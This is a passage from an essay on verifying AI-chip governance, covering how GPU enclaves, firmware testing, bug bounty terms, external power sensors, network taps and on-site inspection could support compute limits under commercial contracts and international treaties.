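Testers need the source code most, and NVIDIA could share it in confidence, as Intel and AMD did. Baker and colleagues argue that disclosure may harm chip companies less than they fear, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. A state with the stolen designs would already have an advantage over an honest tester who lacks them.

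Testers should buy their sample chips from ordinary stock, so that the vendor can't choose the best ones. They would also benefit from special chips with known keys or open debugging ports, which would let them see how close an attack came to working. For a treaty, the United States might have to relax its export controls to let foreign experts receive either kind.

Researchers also need legal protection. Depending on the country, someone who bypasses a chip's defences may face claims under copyright, contract or computer-misuse law. NVIDIA had no bug bounty when Baker and colleagues did their research, but Barlow (2025) announced one in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*. The terms of NVIDIA's public programme don't suit the tests in the table:

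- It covers two sets of software tools, the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit, and leaves out the GPU's security processors.
- It excludes attacks that require physical access.
- Researchers may not disclose a flaw without written consent.
- The highest payment is $15,000.

NVIDIA also runs a disclosure programme that pays nothing. A regulator could make better terms a condition of accepting the hardware. NVIDIA would promise not to sue researchers over tests, including physical ones, on chips they own, and would let them publish their findings after a fixed period whether or not it had a fix.

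Test results also go out of date when firmware changes. NVIDIA issued two editions of its release notes in August 2025, the second for an update to a firmware component that enables confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs. Testers can't repeat months of laboratory work that often, so a reasonable compromise would be to run automated tests and review the changed code after every firmware release, and to repeat the physical tests for each new generation of chips or whenever the start-up code changes.

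Relying parties would then accept only the versions that had passed. When NVIDIA releases an urgent security fix, they would have to reject it until it had been tested and keep accepting a version with a known flaw. Regulators could accept such a fix provisionally, for perhaps 60 days, while testers examine it.

### Use it now, wait, or use something simpler

The best argument for using existing hardware now is that time may be short. Ansari points out that hardware governance is possible because only a few companies can make advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the years it takes to develop better mechanisms. Regulators would also learn from using imperfect tools. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in current GPUs for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing sealed processors for more demanding uses.

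People who favour this approach would combine enclaves with other checks. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, together they have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). But if the same trick defeats two of them, those two count as one check, and the chance falls to 75%. A single trick would probably defeat both an enclave's report and a usage log signed by the same GPU, but it would not defeat a power meter that the inspectors own.

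Others would rather wait for hardware that has passed tests like those above. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, AI chips' security features will have unfixable flaws, though they accept that existing features might be good enough. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A regulator whose rules relied on a flawed chip could therefore be unable to afford replacements and unwilling to admit the flaw. Petrie and colleagues want a new design that every party can inspect, from the source code to the supply chain. They want work on it to start as soon as possible, since waiting only helps if someone is developing the hardware.

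The third option is to keep the AI chip and the verification equipment apart. A sensor or network tap can be simple, both sides can examine it, and inspectors can replace it without touching the GPUs. Baker and colleagues describe how such devices would check a training run. Taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors record the chips' power use. The inspectors then rerun random parts of the declared work on a small "trusted cluster". They supply its chips, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the room. If the results don't match, or if the GPUs used more power than the declared work needs, something is wrong.

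The weakness of these devices is that they have to infer from the outside what a chip is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool them. Researchers have started to study the harder case of deliberate deception. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses power measurements from an H200 and cites a data set with 930 genuine recordings and 680 made to mislead the classifier.

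Sealing the processor and its memory in a tamper-evident case would help protect the processor half of a GPU enclave, because nobody could fit an interposer without leaving traces. Inspectors could open a random sample of the cases to check. The key-wiping enclosure planned for flexHEG would go further. Petrie and colleagues would keep its wiping mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

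On-site inspection needs the least new technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five tamper-proof cameras and four on-chip checks. One proposal has a strict fallback. If inspectors can't verify what the hardware is doing, the operator switches it off and the inspectors verify that it stays off. This is reliable but expensive, and states may not accept foreign inspectors in their most sensitive data centres. It also doesn't cover hidden sites. According to the paper, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

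The arguments for waiting and for using separate devices are convincing for treaties, where a state can spend years on an attack and a flawed sensor is much cheaper to replace than a flawed GPU. They are weaker for commercial contracts, where the alternative to an imperfect enclave is often handing over the data with no protection.

### The same enclave under a contract and under a treaty

Two hypothetical cases use servers with eight Blackwell GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. In the first, an evaluator puts 2,000 secret questions to a developer's model on a server that the two sides rent from a cloud company neither of them controls. In the second, a state has thousands of these servers in its own data centre and uses their reports to show that a training run stayed below a treaty limit. The next table suggests what evidence each case would need.

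| Claim | Evaluation under contract | Treaty verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can extract the device key | A valid certificate and no known theft | Long, unsuccessful attacks by laboratories on both sides |
| Only approved firmware starts | The latest version, with all published fixes | A version that both sides have reviewed, and proof that it stays loaded |
| The evidence comes from this GPU, machine and place | The cloud company's confirmation, and attestation after the handshake | A register of inspected chips, sealed cases and regular visits |
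| Links between GPUs are protected | Encrypted NVLink within the server | Tests of every link in the cluster |
| Someone would detect a compromise and revoke the key | A duty to report incidents, and marked questions | Revocation drills, power sensors and reruns of sampled work |

The evaluator could get most of the evidence in the middle column today, and it can limit the damage if the enclave fails. If it uses only 200 of its 2,000 questions for each model, a breach exposes a tenth of them. It can also include a few marked questions that it has never used elsewhere. If a later model answers those suspiciously well, the evaluator has reason to think they leaked, and the contract can give it a right to compensation. All this depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer. If the developer owns the server, as Google did in its pilot, the evaluator should ask for a sealed case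 or an inspector, or use questions it is willing to have exposed.

For the treaty, most of the evidence in the right-hand column doesn't exist yet, but the enclave's reports could still be useful to inspectors. A report that contradicts the state's declaration deserves attention even if the enclave is weak, because a state is unlikely to forge evidence against itself. A report that supports the declaration is worth less the more easily a cheating state could produce it.

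Suppose that the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that the state is cheating. An honest state always gets a clean report, and a cheat manages to get one with probability *q*. After a clean report, the chance that the state is cheating is

P = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

If *q* is 0.9, the chance falls from 10% to only about 9%. If years of testing have convinced the inspectors that *q* is 0.1, the chance falls to about 1%. The report carries the same signature in both cases, so only the testing justifies the lower figure.

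A newly published attack would raise *q* immediately. The evaluator could postpone its next job until NVIDIA or Intel had a fix, but the treaty inspectors would have to rely on their sensors, reruns and visits until then. The agreement should specify in advance which machines the state must switch off if those checks aren't enough.
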